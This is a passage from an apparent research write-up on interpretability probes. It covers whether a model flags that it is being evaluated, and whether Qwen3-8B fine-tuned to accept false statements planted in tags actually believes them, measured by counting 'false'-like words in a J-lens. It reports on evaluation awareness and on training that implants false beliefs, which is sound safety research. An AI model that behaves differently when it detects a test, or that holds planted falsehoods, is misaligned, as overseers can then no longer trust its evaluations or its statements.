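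The fixed list may have failed partly because it describes a different kind of awareness. Its words "fictional" and "simulation" fit a staged scenario better than an exam, but the model used the symbol on nearly all questions from MMLU, which look like exam questions, and on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The symbol is also an imperfect label. It nearly disappeared when the prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation, as it should, but it stayed rare on tasks involving tools even when the prompt said they were evaluations. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably predicts the symbol.

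### Counting words for "false"

Sutradhar and Roger also used a word list to judge whether their trained models believed the planted statements. They counted how many of the J-lens's top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. The table gives the averages at the end of the tag, when the model had just read the whole statement.

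| Model | Statement in the tag | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged statements | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged statements | False | 0.013 |

The count clearly responds to falsehood in the original model, where it differs sharply between true and false statements. The researchers take the low count in the last row as a sign that the trained model does not treat the statement as false. They also fitted a new lens to each trained model and got similar results, so the drop does not occur because the original lens stopped working.

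The J-lens reflects what the model tends to write, so a low count could mean that the model believes the statement, or only that training has made it less likely to write an objection. The count also fell for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones, which shows that training had reduced these words more generally.

If the count measured belief, the model should keep statements with lower counts more often under push-back. In the model trained to accept tagged statements, the count separated statements the model always abandoned from those it sometimes kept with an AUC of 0.47, about chance. After further training that rewarded the model for using a statement without mentioning the tag, the AUC was 0.79, and the model kept statements with higher counts less often. The two models kept the planted statements in 47% and 55%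 of conversations, so the difference in AUC does not arise simply because one of them always gave in.

The list also includes "confusion" and "misunderstanding", which could appear when a text contradicts itself or is about a misunderstanding. Sutradhar and Roger could test what the count measures by asking the original model to defend a false statement in a debate. If the count also fell in the debate, a low count could mean only that the model was going along with the statement.
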